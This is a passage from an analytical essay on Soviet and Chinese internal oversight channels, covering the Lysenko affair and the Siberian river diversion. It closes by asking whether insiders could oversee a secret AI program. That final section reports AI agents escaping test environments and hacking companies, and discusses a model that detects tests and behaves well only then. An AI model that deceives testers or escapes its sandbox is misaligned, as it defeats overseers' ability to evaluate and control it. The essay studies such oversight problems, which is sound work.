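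These later cases are weaker evidence that weapons were faulty. The official statements combined corruption with political disloyalty, and Xi may have had other reasons to remove men who commanded so much of the army. Some forms of corruption, such as bribes for promotions, would also not affect the quality of weapons. The purges show that Xi could find reasons to remove almost anyone at the top of the military, but he had promoted many of these men himself, some of them after the 2023 scandal had given him reason to look more carefully.

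## Lysenko and the political capture of scientific review

A military representative could test a shell by firing it, but Soviet leaders had to rely on scientists to judge whether a new farming method worked. The Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences existed partly to advise them. It had expert members, held conferences and published the debates, including those from the August 1948 conference where it endorsed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who denied that genes existed.

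### Fast promises and poor trials

Lysenko, a Ukrainian peasant's son, made his name in the late 1920s with vernalization, which means chilling seed before sowing. Winter wheat, normally sown in autumn, often died in hard frosts, but chilled seed could be sown in spring and still ripen that year. The effect is real. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) reports that researchers had studied it since the 19th century without finding that it raised yields. Lysenko claimed that vernalization would raise yields greatly and that treated plants would pass the change on to their offspring.

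The second claim is a form of Lamarckism, the theory that organisms inherit traits their parents acquired during life. Lysenko later added that plants of the same species do not compete with one another. Chinese officials used this idea to justify sowing crops far too densely during the Great Leap Forward.

Much of Lysenko's early evidence came from questionnaires in which collective farms reported their own results. The cytologist Aleksandrov (1993), in *Difficult Years of Soviet Biology*, recalls that Lysenko drew hundreds of farms into his experiments, and that most of his followers knew nothing about controls, replication or statistical significance. Lysenko told them that to get the right result, they mainly had to believe in it.

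Suppose 200 farms try a treatment that does nothing. By luck, half of them harvest 100 kilograms a hectare more from the treated field than from the untreated one, and the other half harvest 100 kilograms less. If all the lucky farms return a questionnaire on the results but only half the unlucky ones do, the average reported gain is 33 kilograms a hectare. According to the popular magazine article Huxley's *Revelations in Science*, the breeder Petr Konstantinov found that the real gain from vernalization was about 4 kilograms a hectare, or roughly half a percent of a typical wheat yield of 700 to 800 kilograms. Farm chairmen under orders to use the method also had a reason to exaggerate their results, much as they did when reporting meat and potatoes.

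In 1929 four leading specialists called vernalization promising but advised thorough testing before farms adopted it. In 1931 the government ordered its immediate use. Collectivization had wrecked farming, and about six million people died in the famine of 1932–33. Geneticists said they needed four or five years to produce a new crop variety, while Lysenko promised one in two or three. Aleksandrov compares the authorities to a gravely ill patient ready to trust any healer. The authorities also liked Lysenko's plain "proletarian" manner, according to the essay *Lysenkoism in Biology*.

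By 1935 vernalization had proved laborious and had sometimes reduced germination. Lysenko blamed enemies and moved on to other remedies, including planting potatoes in summer in the south and sowing winter wheat in unplowed stubble in Siberia.

Meanwhile, the state was killing or imprisoning the people best qualified to judge Lysenko. It shot 12 of the agricultural academy's 52 full members between 1936 and 1938. Lysenko became the academy's president in 1938. Police arrested its founding president, the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, in 1940, and he died of starvation in prison in 1943. At Vavilov's plant institute, at least ten leading researchers were shot or died in prison, and 12 others spent years in prison or exile.

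### Stalin edits the report

After the war, Soviet biologists kept criticizing Lysenko, including in many letters to the party's Central Committee. In December 1945, leaders of the main Academy of Sciences protested against his election to its governing presidium. These warnings reached the party leadership, and Yuri Zhdanov, the 29-year-old head of the Central Committee's science department, took them up in a lecture to party officials on April 10, 1948.

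Lysenko complained to Stalin and, when he got no answer, offered to resign. In *Stalin och Lysenko*, the historian and biologist Zhores Medvedev (2003) reconstructs what happened next from memoirs and a minister's diary. At a Politburo meeting in late May, Stalin demanded punishment for the officials behind the lecture, including Yuri's father Andrei Zhdanov, then the party's second-ranking leader. On May 31 Stalin said that the party had no room for personal opinions. He admitted that Lysenko had made mistakes as a scientist and needed supervision, but would not let anyone destroy him.

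Andrei Zhdanov planned to settle the matter with a party directive, and his staff had a report ready by July 7. Stalin rejected the plan. He wanted Lysenko to deliver the report at a scientific conference, which Stalin took charge of organizing. A party order would have told biologists what to say, but a vote of confidence from their own academy would also make it look as though they had reached that conclusion themselves.

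On the night of July 27, Stalin spent an hour taking Lysenko through his corrections to the 49-page draft. The corrections improved the writing but did not fix the errors in the biology. Where Lysenko had written that all science is based on class, Stalin noted, "Ha, ha, ha … and mathematics? And Darwin?" He cut the section on the false foundations of bourgeois biology and changed "bourgeois genetics" to "reactionary genetics". He also added a passage saying that the Lamarckians had been closer to the truth than the followers of August Weismann, the German biologist who rejected the inheritance of acquired traits.

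He also told Lysenko to announce that the Central Committee had read and approved the report, which Medvedev says was untrue.

### Eight dissenters out of 56 speakers

The session opened on July 31 before about 700 people. The academy had 35 newly appointed full members, and 47 full members attended, according to the official verbatim record. Lysenko's speech took up the first day. On the second day, participants visited his experimental farm to see branching wheat, which he had promised Stalin would yield 15,000 kilograms a hectare, about 20 times the usual harvest.

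In the debate that followed, eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics or the freedom to study it, and some of them argued well. The physiologist Boris Zavadovskii pointed out that farms had sown millions of hectares with wheat and rye that geneticists had bred. The geneticist Joseph Rapoport described how chemicals that cause mutations could speed up breeding. Some participants still believed that the party would not decide a scientific question.

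In his closing remarks in *Lysenko on the Situation in Biological Science*, Lysenko (1948) said that somebody had sent him a note asking for the Central Committee's view. He replied that the Committee "has examined my report and approved it", and the audience stood and applauded. Three of the eight dissenters recanted at once and four did so later. Rapoport refused, and the party expelled him.

The announcement came after the debate, so the eight had already identified themselves. The academy printed 200,000 copies of the proceedings, which contained objections, replies and an overwhelming majority. The majority was useless as evidence, like the cheering in Gehlbach and Luo's model, because nobody could safely join the other side.

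### Dismissals and destroyed stocks

Two days after the session, the Central Committee secretariat began replacing the heads of biology and agronomy schools. On August 23 the minister of higher education ordered the dismissal of everyone who had actively fought Lysenko's doctrine. Borinskaya and colleagues cite an estimate by Vladimir Strunnikov, who led an official commission on the history of Soviet genetics. He counted 127 teachers dismissed that autumn, including 66 professors, and estimated that several thousand people in all were dismissed, demoted or removed from leading posts.

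Moscow State University dismissed all the staff of its genetics and Darwinism departments. Officials withdrew and destroyed textbooks, along with mutant strains that geneticists needed for experiments. At least three scientists killed themselves. The Academy of Sciences promised to develop Lysenko's biology in its institutes and journals. But its president, Sergei Vavilov, had the Academy run its own purge, and it lost fewer people than the universities did. He was Nikolai Vavilov's brother, and wrote in his diary that everything was "so sad and shameful".

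Able scientists who stayed had to disguise their work. The breeder Pavel Luk'ianenko had used genetic methods to produce a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease, but told the 1948 session that he owed it to Lysenko's school. His claim protected a valuable crop, but it also gave the leadership evidence for Lysenko's theory that he knew was false.

Foreign geneticists recognized Lysenko's errors and could criticize them openly. Theodosius Dobzhansky translated one of Lysenko's books into English in 1946 so that colleagues could judge it for themselves, and in 1948 the American Nobel laureate Hermann Muller resigned from the Soviet Academy in protest. But during the Cold War, support from foreigners made Soviet geneticists look disloyal. Soviet leaders could also dismiss foreign criticism as hostile propaganda, so the critics were unable to get the errors corrected.

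### The letter of 1955

Stalin eventually learned of Lysenko's failures. In 1952 he allowed a botanical journal to criticize Lysenko, but he died the following March. Nikita Khrushchev, who also needed better harvests, accepted a new set of promises from Lysenko.

On October 11, 1955, scientists sent the Central Committee's presidium a 21-page letter attacking Lysenko's theories and his hold on biology. Aleksandrov wrote it with two colleagues, and more than 300 people signed it or supporting letters. The signers included the physicists Lev Landau and Igor Tamm, along with Yakov Zel'dovich and Yuli Khariton from the nuclear weapons program. Weapons designers were hard to replace, and because they had no post in biology to win, they were less likely than biologists to look like jealous rivals when they attacked Lysenko.

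Khrushchev called the letter outrageous, but it helped force Lysenko out of the agricultural academy's presidency in 1956, making it the most successful internal warning of the affair. The public could not read it until *Pravda* printed most of it in 1989.

Physicists also gave geneticists somewhere to work. In 1956 and 1957 the Academy of Sciences set up genetics laboratories inside its physics institutes. Ichikawa (2012), in *Against Lysenkoites' Hegemony*, explains that the nuclear program had made the effects of radiation on living things an urgent subject, which brought genetics back to the attention of the Academy's leaders. Research on hereditary radiation damage was difficult without accepting that genes existed. The Academy also founded an Institute of Cytology and Genetics in Novosibirsk, Siberia, but *Protiv gegemonii lysenkoistov*, also by Ichikawa, dates the end of Lysenko's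 dominance to as late as 1965.

Khrushchev kept Lysenko as an adviser, had the Novosibirsk institute's first director removed, and let Lysenko return as president of the agricultural academy in 1961. The Academy of Sciences was harder to control because it elected its members by secret ballot. In June 1964 it voted down Lysenko's ally Nikolai Nuzhdin after Tamm and the physicist Andrei Sakharov spoke against him, and Khrushchev was furious.

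### Cows at Gorki Leninskie

Khrushchev lost power in October 1964. Early the next year, the Academy of Sciences sent a commission to Lysenko's experimental farm at Gorki Leninskie, near Moscow, to check claims he had been making for about a decade.

The most important claim concerned the fat content of milk. Lysenko had crossed bulls of the Jersey breed, whose cows give milk high in fat, with larger cows that give more milk. He said that if farmers fed the pregnant cows generously, later generations would keep producing high-fat milk however little Jersey ancestry they had. Genetics predicts that the fat content will fall as the Jersey ancestry does. Suppose Jersey milk contains 6% fat and the other breed's contains 4%. If the difference comes from many genes with small effects, the first cross should average 5%. Breeding those animals back to the larger breed should give 4.5%, and doing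 so again should give 4.25%.

The inspectors compared the cows' ancestry with their milk yield and its fat content. Fat content fell as the share of Jersey ancestry fell, and the amount of milk per cow had dropped since the 1950s. The farm had also been culling cows that gave thin milk, which by itself raises a herd's average fat content. Its crop results didn't prove that its methods worked either, because it had more machinery and fertilizer than ordinary farms and had not run proper comparisons. Other farms had bought its crossbred bulls and risked spoiling their own herds.

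The farm had been weighing milk and recording calves for years, and a competent dairy specialist could have done much the same analysis in the 1950s. But no inspector had been allowed to investigate.

Lysenko lost the directorship of the Institute of Genetics in 1965, but his supporters kept many posts. Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the 1948 session, ran the agricultural academy until 1978, and an unwritten ban on criticizing Lysenko lasted until the mid-1980s.

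### Ideology, patrons and rivals

Historians disagree about why the leadership backed Lysenko for so long. One explanation is ideological: Lysenko called genetics idealist and bourgeois, and Aleksandrov blames the disaster on the party's use of biology in its ideological struggle. Stalin's edits fit this explanation poorly, since he mocked the claim that all science has a class basis. David Joravsky, in *The Lysenko Affair*, emphasizes the farm crisis and officials' impatience with experts more than ideology.

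Medvedev stresses the role of Stalin, who had been a convinced Lamarckian since his youth and took up modifying plants as a hobby. The quarrel also gave Georgy Malenkov a chance to weaken his rival Andrei Zhdanov. Nikolai Krementsov looks instead at the scientific community, where rival groups competed for patrons in the party and learned to use its language. He also points to the Cold War, which helps explain the timing. Valery Soyfer emphasizes Lysenko's dishonesty and the dictatorship that rewarded it.

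Patronage best explains Lysenko's rise and fall. The official philosophy changed little between 1948 and 1965, but his position weakened when Stalin's support wavered, recovered under Khrushchev and collapsed within months of Khrushchev's removal. The other explanations are still needed to show why these leaders wanted to believe him and why so many scientists helped him.

### Why physics largely escaped

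Party ideologists also planned a session to condemn quantum physics and relativity, and Borinskaya and colleagues say that only the military importance of nuclear research prevented it. Aleksandrov gives physicists some credit for fighting off such attacks, and adds that it is much easier to pose as an expert in biology than in physics or mathematics.

Stalin could also learn from results. Medvedev argues that the American and British success with the atomic bomb convinced Stalin that scientific progress depended more on resources than on ideology, and the government tripled the science budget in March 1946. But Stalin also concluded that each science needed a single leader, and he apparently expected Lysenko to do for biology what Igor Kurchatov, the head of the bomb project, was doing for physics.

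The Soviet Union successfully tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, and nobody could have built it while ignoring the physics that made it work. A harvest was harder to judge, because it depended on the weather and local officials may have inflated the figures they sent to Moscow. Genetics did have successes that anyone could see growing in a field, but Luk'ianenko could credit his wheat to Lysenko without affecting how well it grew.

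Soviet leaders protected the physics they wanted because the military needed it, but they did not always want warnings about safety, such as the Kurchatov Institute's request for new control rods before the Chernobyl accident.

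## How Soviet scientists helped stop the Siberian river diversion

In the mid-1980s members of the Academy of Sciences attacked a plan, approved by the party leadership, to send water from northern and Siberian rivers to the dry south. The leadership stopped the project in August 1986, and the scientists kept their posts. In 1948, by contrast, Soviet biologists had to applaud Lysenko's theory because Stalin had approved it. The river diversion is the best Soviet evidence that experts inside the system could correct the leadership's mistake, although a new leader, a tight budget and a group of angry writers also helped the scientists.

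### Water for the south

About 84% of the Soviet Union's river water flowed north and east through thinly populated land to the Arctic and Pacific oceans. Three quarters of the population lived in the south and west, which had the other 16%. Proposals to redirect Siberian water date back to 1871, according to Micklin (1991) in *The Water Management Crisis in Soviet Central Asia*. In Pravda's *A Plan to Move Rivers* (1971), a chief engineer on the diversion project presented it as a rational correction of nature's uneven distribution of water.

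By the end of the 1970s, planners had detailed designs for two schemes. The European scheme would move water from northern rivers into the Volga, which feeds the Caspian Sea, starting with 5.8 cubic kilometers a year. The Siberian scheme would take 27.2 cubic kilometers a year, roughly 7% of the Ob's flow, from the Ob and its tributary the Irtysh, and carry it 2,500 kilometers south by canal to the Aral Sea basin. The Aral Sea was drying up because farms had taken so much water from the rivers that fed it. About 90% of the Siberian water was also meant for irrigation, so the sea would have gained mainly from water draining off the fields.

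The designers estimated that the first Siberian phase would cost 32 billion rubles, 14 billion for the main works and 18 billion for distributing the water. By the end of 1984 the government had approved the first European stage, and builders had started on access roads, concrete plants and housing.

### The water ministry's control over the evidence

The Ministry of Land Reclamation and Water Management, created in 1965, had the most to gain from the diversions. Its institute, Soyuzgiprovodkhoz, designed them, and the ministry built irrigation systems.

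The ministry had also blocked a rival's attempt to check its work, according to *Building a Soviet Eco-Power while Looking at the Capitalist World* (Coumel, 2019). In March 1965 Evgenii Fedorov, who ran the weather and hydrology service, asked the government to put his service in charge of monitoring and protecting water, arguing mainly that the service neither used nor polluted it. The water minister won the support of Andrei Kirilenko, a member of the party's top leadership, and the head of the state science committee had the request taken off the agenda.

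The planners paid for research on the diversion's likely effects, and more than 120 research and planning bodies took part from 1976 to 1980. The Academy's Institute of Water Problems, under Grigory Voropayev, led the environmental work and agreed with the designers that the harm would be acceptable. Micklin considers many of the studies serious and credible, but critics accused both the Institute and the designers' institute of bias and even of falsifying data. They said the two institutes had understated costs, exaggerated benefits and kept outside reviewers away. Tolmazin (1988), in *Trends in Soviet Policies for Developing Water Resources*, writes that Soviet leaders liked to have "a small circle of obedient scientists" settle environmental questions. Many more people than that worked on the diversion, but only a small group drew the overall conclusions.

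### Why the Caspian forecast failed

The Caspian Sea fell sharply in the 1930s and then more slowly until 1977, when it stood about 29 meters below the Baltic. The case for the European scheme rested on forecasts that the sea would keep falling as farms and factories took more water from the Volga.

Mishchenko, Zelikin and Zelikina (1995), in *Nonlinear Stochastic Models for Water Level Dynamics in Closed Lakes*, explain the method. The Caspian has no outlet to the ocean, so its volume changes each year by

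*inflow* − *e* × *area* − *withdrawals* − *outflow*.

Here *e* is the yearly depth of evaporation minus rainfall, and the outflow goes to a shallow gulf on the eastern shore. Nobody objected to this standard equation, but the forecasters used it badly. They replaced river inflow and evaporation, which both vary a great deal, with long-run averages, and they assumed that the sea's area changes linearly with its level.

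Suppose rivers bring in 300 cubic kilometers a year, *e* is 0.75 meters, and no water flows out to the gulf. The sea is in balance when it covers 400,000 square kilometers, because 0.75 meters over that area is 300 cubic kilometers. If farms then take 15 cubic kilometers a year, the sea falls until it covers 380,000 square kilometers, where it is in balance again. If farms take more every year, the forecast sea level must fall every year, because withdrawals are the only item in the calculation that the forecaster allows to change.

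But a 5% rise in river flow, from 300 to 315, would cancel those withdrawals, and a larger rise would make the sea grow. The forecasters gave margins of error, but a planner who looked only at the central forecast would still have seen the sea never recover.

The Caspian rose by 2.5 meters from 1978 to 1996, according to the Astrakhan geographer Bukharitsyn. The sea covers about 380,000 square kilometers, so it must have gained around 53 cubic kilometers of water a year, some nine times what the first stage of the European diversion would have delivered. People had put up permanent buildings on seabed left dry when the sea retreated earlier. When the government approved construction of the diversion in 1984, the sea had been rising for about seven years.

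Mishchenko and colleagues mainly blamed the straight-line assumption. Shallow water warms quickly and evaporates faster, so a more realistic equation can have two stable sea levels, and the sea may move between them. They may be right, but they were promoting their own theory, and the use of averages is enough to explain why the forecast missed the rise. A better equation would still not have predicted when the next wet years would begin.

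Other forecasters had done better. In 1970 K. I. Smirnova used patterns of air pressure to predict the sea's level for the next 19 years, and came within about 30 centimeters. This may have been luck, since so many forecasts were in circulation. But hydrologists began to treat such methods as unscientific in the mid-1970s, just as planning for the diversion became serious. The disagreement among forecasters was a sign that nobody knew how the sea's level would change, and the official method hid that uncertainty.

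### The critics inside the Academy

Economists had objected to the Siberian canal for years. Abel Aganbegyan, who had called official Soviet statistics absurd, said in 1979 that it had no economic justification, according to Marcy's *Perestroika*.

In March 1982 the demographer Viktor Perevedentsev published a similar argument in a national weekly, translated by Seventeen Moments in Soviet History as *The Idea Is Intriguing, But …*. He calculated that the canal, at its official cost of 14 billion rubles, would deliver about 14 billion cubic meters of water a year to the fields, or one cubic meter of yearly supply for each ruble of construction. For the project to pay for itself in ten years, as supporters said it would, each cubic meter would have to earn 10 kopecks a year after the farm's other costs, not counting the cost of local ditches. The Uzbek Academy of Sciences replied in April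 with *The Project Does Not Brook Dilettantism*, which accused him of disregarding the work of 150 organizations, including 23 institutes of the Soviet Academy.

Some of the official figures were easy to check. Micklin subtracts the water lost on the way and the share for towns and industry, which leaves 19.6 cubic kilometers for farms. The planners claimed this would irrigate 4.5 million hectares, which works out to about 4,355 cubic meters per hectare. Farms in the Aral basin used far more than that. If they needed twice as much, the project would irrigate half the land, and the cost per hectare would rise from about 7,100 rubles to 14,200.

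The mathematicians challenged the Caspian Sea forecast. The best known of them was Lev Pontryagin, one of the most respected mathematicians in the country. In November 1985 the bureau of the Academy's mathematics division declared the forecasting method scientifically unsound. The mathematicians had no stake in building canals or promoting a rival water institute, and by then measurements showed that the sea was rising.

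Alexander Yanshin, a geologist and vice president of the Academy, led the wider opposition. Several of the Academy's divisions assessed the project negatively, and a group of academicians signed a letter to the Central Committee that he had drafted. He warned of water shortages in Siberia, smaller fish stocks, and fires in dried-out peat marshes. Pontryagin also wrote to Gorbachev personally.

Because of Yanshin's rank, and because Voropayev's institute belonged to the same Academy, the ministry could no longer claim that scientists agreed with it. Leaders now had two conflicting opinions from the country's highest scientific body, one of them from an institute that had worked on the project for years. Even leaders who did not understand the equation could see that they should be careful.

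### From approval to cancellation

Gorbachev became party leader in March 1985, and by that summer newspapers could again criticize the diversions, after several years in which officials had discouraged it. The economic guidelines issued after the party congress of February 1986 left out further design or construction work and called only for more study. In March a deputy head of the state planning agency told reporters that the country could manage without the northern water "at present", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Drop Plan to Divert Northern River Flow*.

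On August 14, 1986, the party and government formally ended planning and construction on the European scheme and stopped design work on the Siberian one. They told scientists to continue research on moving water between river basins, with more attention to ecology and cost. Officials had already announced in March that they were dropping the plan, so the Chernobyl accident in April cannot explain that announcement, though it may have made the formal decision easier.

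### Why the leadership changed its mind

Micklin thinks cost was the main reason the diversion was stopped. Gorbachev and his advisers, including Aganbegyan, thought that repairing leaky irrigation systems and farming dry land better would produce more food for less money. One critic estimated that the first Siberian phase would cost 45 to 100 billion rubles, up to three times the official figure.

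But the plan had been expensive under Leonid Brezhnev too, and Aganbegyan had said so in 1979. The change of leader seems to best explain why the plan was stopped in 1986. Gorbachev had not staked his reputation on the diversions, and he wanted to show that he would spend money differently. Lysenko's fall soon after Khrushchev's fits the same pattern.

The writers' influence is harder to judge. Russian nationalist writers feared that reservoirs and canals would ruin the villages and landscapes of the north, and they attacked the plan bitterly in the press. The Los Angeles Times called its cancellation a victory for them. Micklin, however, suspects that officials encouraged the criticism of 1985. If he is right, the campaign was partly a result of the leadership's doubts. It could still have made it harder for leaders to abandon those doubts, because they would have looked foolish approving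 a plan after letting the whole country read about its faults.

Some of the public criticism was also wrong. A later article in *Literaturnaya gazeta* complains that millions of people protested against reversing the Siberian rivers, which nobody had intended. As early as 1980, The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviets revive gigantic plan to water Asian deserts with Siberian rivers* reported that Soviet environmental officials feared changes in weather across the Northern Hemisphere. Tolmazin also thought severe effects on that scale were possible. According to Micklin, careful Western studies agreed with Soviet experts that the first Siberian phase would not change the world's weather, and the harm would have been mostly local or regional. He thinks critics exaggerated the ecological dangers after 1985 to support a decision that was really about investment.

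The scientists probably did not stop the plan by themselves. They gave a leader who was already inclined to cancel it respectable reasons for doing so, and they made it hard for the ministry to vouch for the forecasts. Experts may have done more in one case in the early 1960s, when the leadership seriously considered moving about 40 cubic kilometers of water a year from the European north to the Caspian basin. Micklin says that opposition from water and resource specialists led it to abandon the scheme. This happened without a free press, though the leadership was soon planning diversions again.

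### How internal the dispute was

Yanshin and Pontryagin worked for the state and addressed their objections to its leaders, so they count as an internal channel under the definition used here. But the ministry did not control them, and the Academy still chose its own members. Perevedentsev's article and the writers' campaign were public, although an editor or censor could have stopped them. Sergei Zalygin, one of the leading writers, had trained as a hydraulic engineer and could argue with the designers on technical points. Given this public opposition, it is impossible to say that private expert advice alone would have been enough.

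The critics also had unusually good evidence. They could compare the forecast with the actual sea level, and they could make most of the cost argument with only arithmetic and a few published figures. The physicists who worried about Chernobyl's control rods had no such public test.

After the critics won, they were not very tolerant of research themselves. The decree of August 1986 required more work on water transfers, but basic research virtually stopped. In June 1988 *Pravda* printed opposing articles by Voropayev and Zalygin, and Zalygin used his to attack the work that was still going on. Voropayev had to resign that September.

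### Attempts to bring the plan back

Cancelling the diversion did not help the Aral Sea. Between 1960 and 1987, its level dropped nearly 13 meters and its area shrank by 40%, according to Micklin's *Desiccation of the Aral Sea*. Micklin thought that saving the sea might still require Siberian water. In June 1990 the presidents of the four Central Asian republics and Kazakhstan called for a return to the idea. Uzbekistan's president raised it again in 2002, with support from the mayor of Moscow.

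River diversion is under discussion again in Russia. RuNews24 reported that supporters at the St. Petersburg economic forum in June 2026 proposed pipes instead of a canal. In October, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the academician Gennady Matishov and a colleague suggested sending 50 to 60 cubic kilometers a year from northern rivers into the Volga, with some of it going on to the Don. That is around ten times the volume of the first stage that the government cancelled in 1986. The Don has been short of water for almost 20 years, but northern hydrologists, ecologists and economists oppose the plan.

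The new diversion proposals have much less research behind them than the Soviet plan did. Goble (2026), in *Unlike in Soviet Times, Siberian River Diversion Now 'More a Political Slogan*, quotes Aleksandr Puzanov, deputy director of the Academy's water institute in Siberia, as saying that Moscow set up a network of research centers to study the Soviet plan and that today's talk is mostly a slogan.

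Uzbekistan, which would have received much of the water, has since accepted the argument that Gorbachev's advisers made. In November 2026, Daryo's *Uzbekistan Prioritizes Water-Saving Technologies Over Siberian Water Transfer Project* reported that the country preferred investing in saving water to a Siberian transfer estimated at $100 billion. Uzbekistan's water ministry said that better irrigation and canals had saved 10.69 cubic kilometers that year, nearly 40% of what the first phase of the Siberian project was supposed to take from the Ob and Irtysh.

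## Whether internal channels could oversee a secret AI program

Opponents of the Soviet river diversion could compare the official forecast with the actual level of the Caspian Sea. Outsiders would have no similar way to check a secret AI program, so a leader would depend on warnings from inside it. The program might be run by an army laboratory, or it might just be a company's work on its next model in the months before release.

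### Four dangers and who would notice them

The hardest danger to detect is a model that behaves well only because it recognizes a test. An engineer might catch it by comparing its behavior in tests and in ordinary use, or by finding that it had got around the limits of its test environment. Moonshot's Kimi K3 model got around such limits at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The British testers were examining a model Moonshot had already released, but in a secret program the laboratory's own staff or a closed scientific review would have to do this work.

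Party committees and discipline inspectors would probably miss the model's deception, as the KGB missed the flaw in the control rods at Chernobyl. A tester who did report it might have only a few odd transcripts as evidence, while the director could point to thousands of normal ones. Scientific review has the best chance of catching the deception, provided the reviewers can design their own tests. If the model recognizes a test, every team that uses it will be misled.

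A dangerous capability, such as skill at breaking into power grids, is easier to find because testers can define it in advance. If the army ordered the capability, the laboratory would be proud to report it and the military representatives would confirm it. The leader would believe them but might treat the report as good news. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. A leader who shared his worry might want a Chinese model that could do the same to other countries, and would then not act on the warning.

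State security would be most useful against theft. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Detecting copying requires watching who opens which files and what leaves the building, which secrecy officers already do. Leaders are also easily persuaded that foreign spies are a threat. Officers who let a thief in would have a motive to hide it, so a second service should check the records. Journalists and foreign scientists could help very little. Theft is not a concern for some of China's best-known models, because Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 all have public weights, as Zhou Li (2026) notes in a Chinese commentary on AI governance.

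If a laboratory hid an accident, the closest parallel would be Wuhan in January 2020, when many people knew about the outbreak and their superiors told them to wait. Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, escapes its test environment and the laboratory's director has the records deleted. Discipline inspectors are good at finding altered records, and a technician could call their hotline, so they might well discover the escape, though perhaps months later. Beijing would find out sooner if the laboratory's systems automatically sent it copies of the records.

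If the agent breaks into other people's computers, the victims may also notice. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in 2026 agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. One victim, the AI model hosting website Hugging Face, investigated the break-in itself using an open Chinese model. No laboratory can order outside victims to keep quiet, but they can raise the alarm only after an agent has escaped.

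### The case for relying on insiders

If an AI program is truly secret, insiders may be the only people who can realistically inspect it. People with clearances can read the training records, question the staff and run the model thousands of times, while a journalist may not know that the building exists.

A leader who believes a warning can also stop the work that day, without waiting for a court or a legislature. In January 2020 the Chinese government sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, three days after Zhong Nanshan's warning on television. In the United States no single institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation or release decisions, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. China also divides responsibility, among at least eight bodies including the internet regulator, the planning agency, state security and the army,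 but the top leader can overrule all of them.

Secrecy also has advantages. If a report that a model can break a widely used security system were published, rivals would learn that this is possible and roughly how to try it. A rival that learned the program had paused might speed up its own. Engineers may also describe a fault more frankly if they know the description will stay secret.

The strongest argument that internal channels could oversee a secret AI program is that leaders would have a motive to make them work. Communist leaders worked hard to learn about popular unrest because it threatened them, and an AI system that escaped human control would threaten them too. Xi Jinping apparently takes this possibility seriously. In July 2026 he called on governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", as translated in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*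 (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American research institute.

### The case against

A leader who is alarmed about AI in general may still not want to hear that his own favorite project is dangerous. In 1959, Mao Zedong was worried about hungry peasants, but he still purged Peng Dehuai for criticizing the Great Leap Forward.

China's inspectors are trained to find graft and disloyalty, and they may also mistake a technical objection for disloyalty. Beijing could fix this fairly easily by adding AI researchers to the inspection teams.

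The inspectors' dependence on one leader is harder to fix. State security, the discipline inspectors and the army report separately, but the leader can end the career of anyone who runs them. The working paper *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models how this gets worse over time. Repression makes a ruler safer for now but makes losing power later worse for him. He therefore chooses subordinates more for loyalty and less for competence, and makes more mistakes. Subordinates who know better have no chance to stop a bad decision. In the model this can happen even to rational rulers of states with well-developed institutions, so having many inspectorates is not enough protection.

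Once such a leader has decided, a tester has nobody to appeal to. In a country with independent courts and an opposition, the tester could at least go to a judge or a legislator, though secrecy laws might make that a crime.

Outsiders also cannot repeat the tests in a closed review and publish what they find. If five approved experts declare a model safe, nobody else can discover whether their test was too easy. Trofim Lysenko's claims about his cows lasted for years for much the same reason. A leader could improve on this by having a second group repeat the test in secret, but its members would know what result he hoped for.

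### The arithmetic of shared failure

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters that one leader controls all the channels. Suppose there are five internal channels, and each has a 50% chance of getting a warning acted on. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.5^5 = 97%.

Now suppose there is a 60% chance that the leader is so committed to the project that all five channels fall silent together. They can then succeed only in the other 40% of cases, so the overall chance falls to 0.4 × 97%, or 39%. With *n* channels that each succeed with probability *p*, and a probability *c* that the leader's commitment silences all of them, the formula is

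(1 − *c*) × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*).

However many channels the leader adds, the result cannot rise above 1 − *c*, which is 40% here. An outside channel that the leader cannot silence does more, even if it is weaker than any of the internal ones:

| Illustrative arrangement | Chance that a warning leads to action |
|---|---|
| Five independent internal channels | 97% |
| Five channels, all silenced 60% of the time | 39% |
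| Ten channels, all silenced 60% of the time | 40% |
| Five channels, plus an outside one with a 30% chance | 57% |
| Five channels, plus an outside one with a 5% chance | 42% |
| Five channels, all silenced 40% of the time | 58% |

The 30% chance is generous for a program that outsiders cannot enter. The true figure may be closer to 5%, in which case the outside channel adds little, and making the leader less likely to silence everyone would help much more than letting foreigners criticize from a distance.

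The example optimistically assumes that all five internal channels can notice the danger. Perhaps only scientific review could notice a model that deceives its testers. A single review team that is silenced 60% of the time has a 20% chance of success. Adding a second, equally good team would raise that to 30%, so extra channels are worth having when few people can see the problem.

### AI that confirms the leader's mistakes

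Leaders may also use AI to learn what is happening in their own country. In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue that this could leave autocrats worse informed. They describe governments as feedback systems that try a policy and then find out whether it worked. Autocracies have fewer ways to correct errors than democracies, which learn from votes and a critical press. Machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data, can then reinforce those errors.

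For example, a government might train software on arrest records to find possible dissidents. The software picks out people like those the police have already arrested, the police arrest more of them, and the new records seem to confirm its predictions. Democracies have the same problem with biased policing software, but the people it harms can protest and go to court. Farrell and his coauthors also point to Xi's campaign against poverty, which he presented as a success for big data and AI. Xi later acknowledged that some officials had moved villagers into city apartments to improve the poverty figures.

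*Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, an essay in a Georgetown University journal, takes the opposing view that AI strengthens authoritarian rule because it can improve surveillance, automate violence and replace workers whose labor gives them bargaining power. This does little to rebut Farrell and his coauthors, because a government can become better at controlling people while understanding them less.

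A better reply is that AI could bypass the officials who filter bad news to protect their chances of promotion. Software could read every complaint in a prefecture, or every test record in a laboratory, without a propaganda department deciding what to leave out. In the policing example, the government's own suspicions also shaped the data, which is less of a problem with an engineer's raw measurements. So AI would probably be more useful for finding a hidden accident than for learning whether people support the leader.

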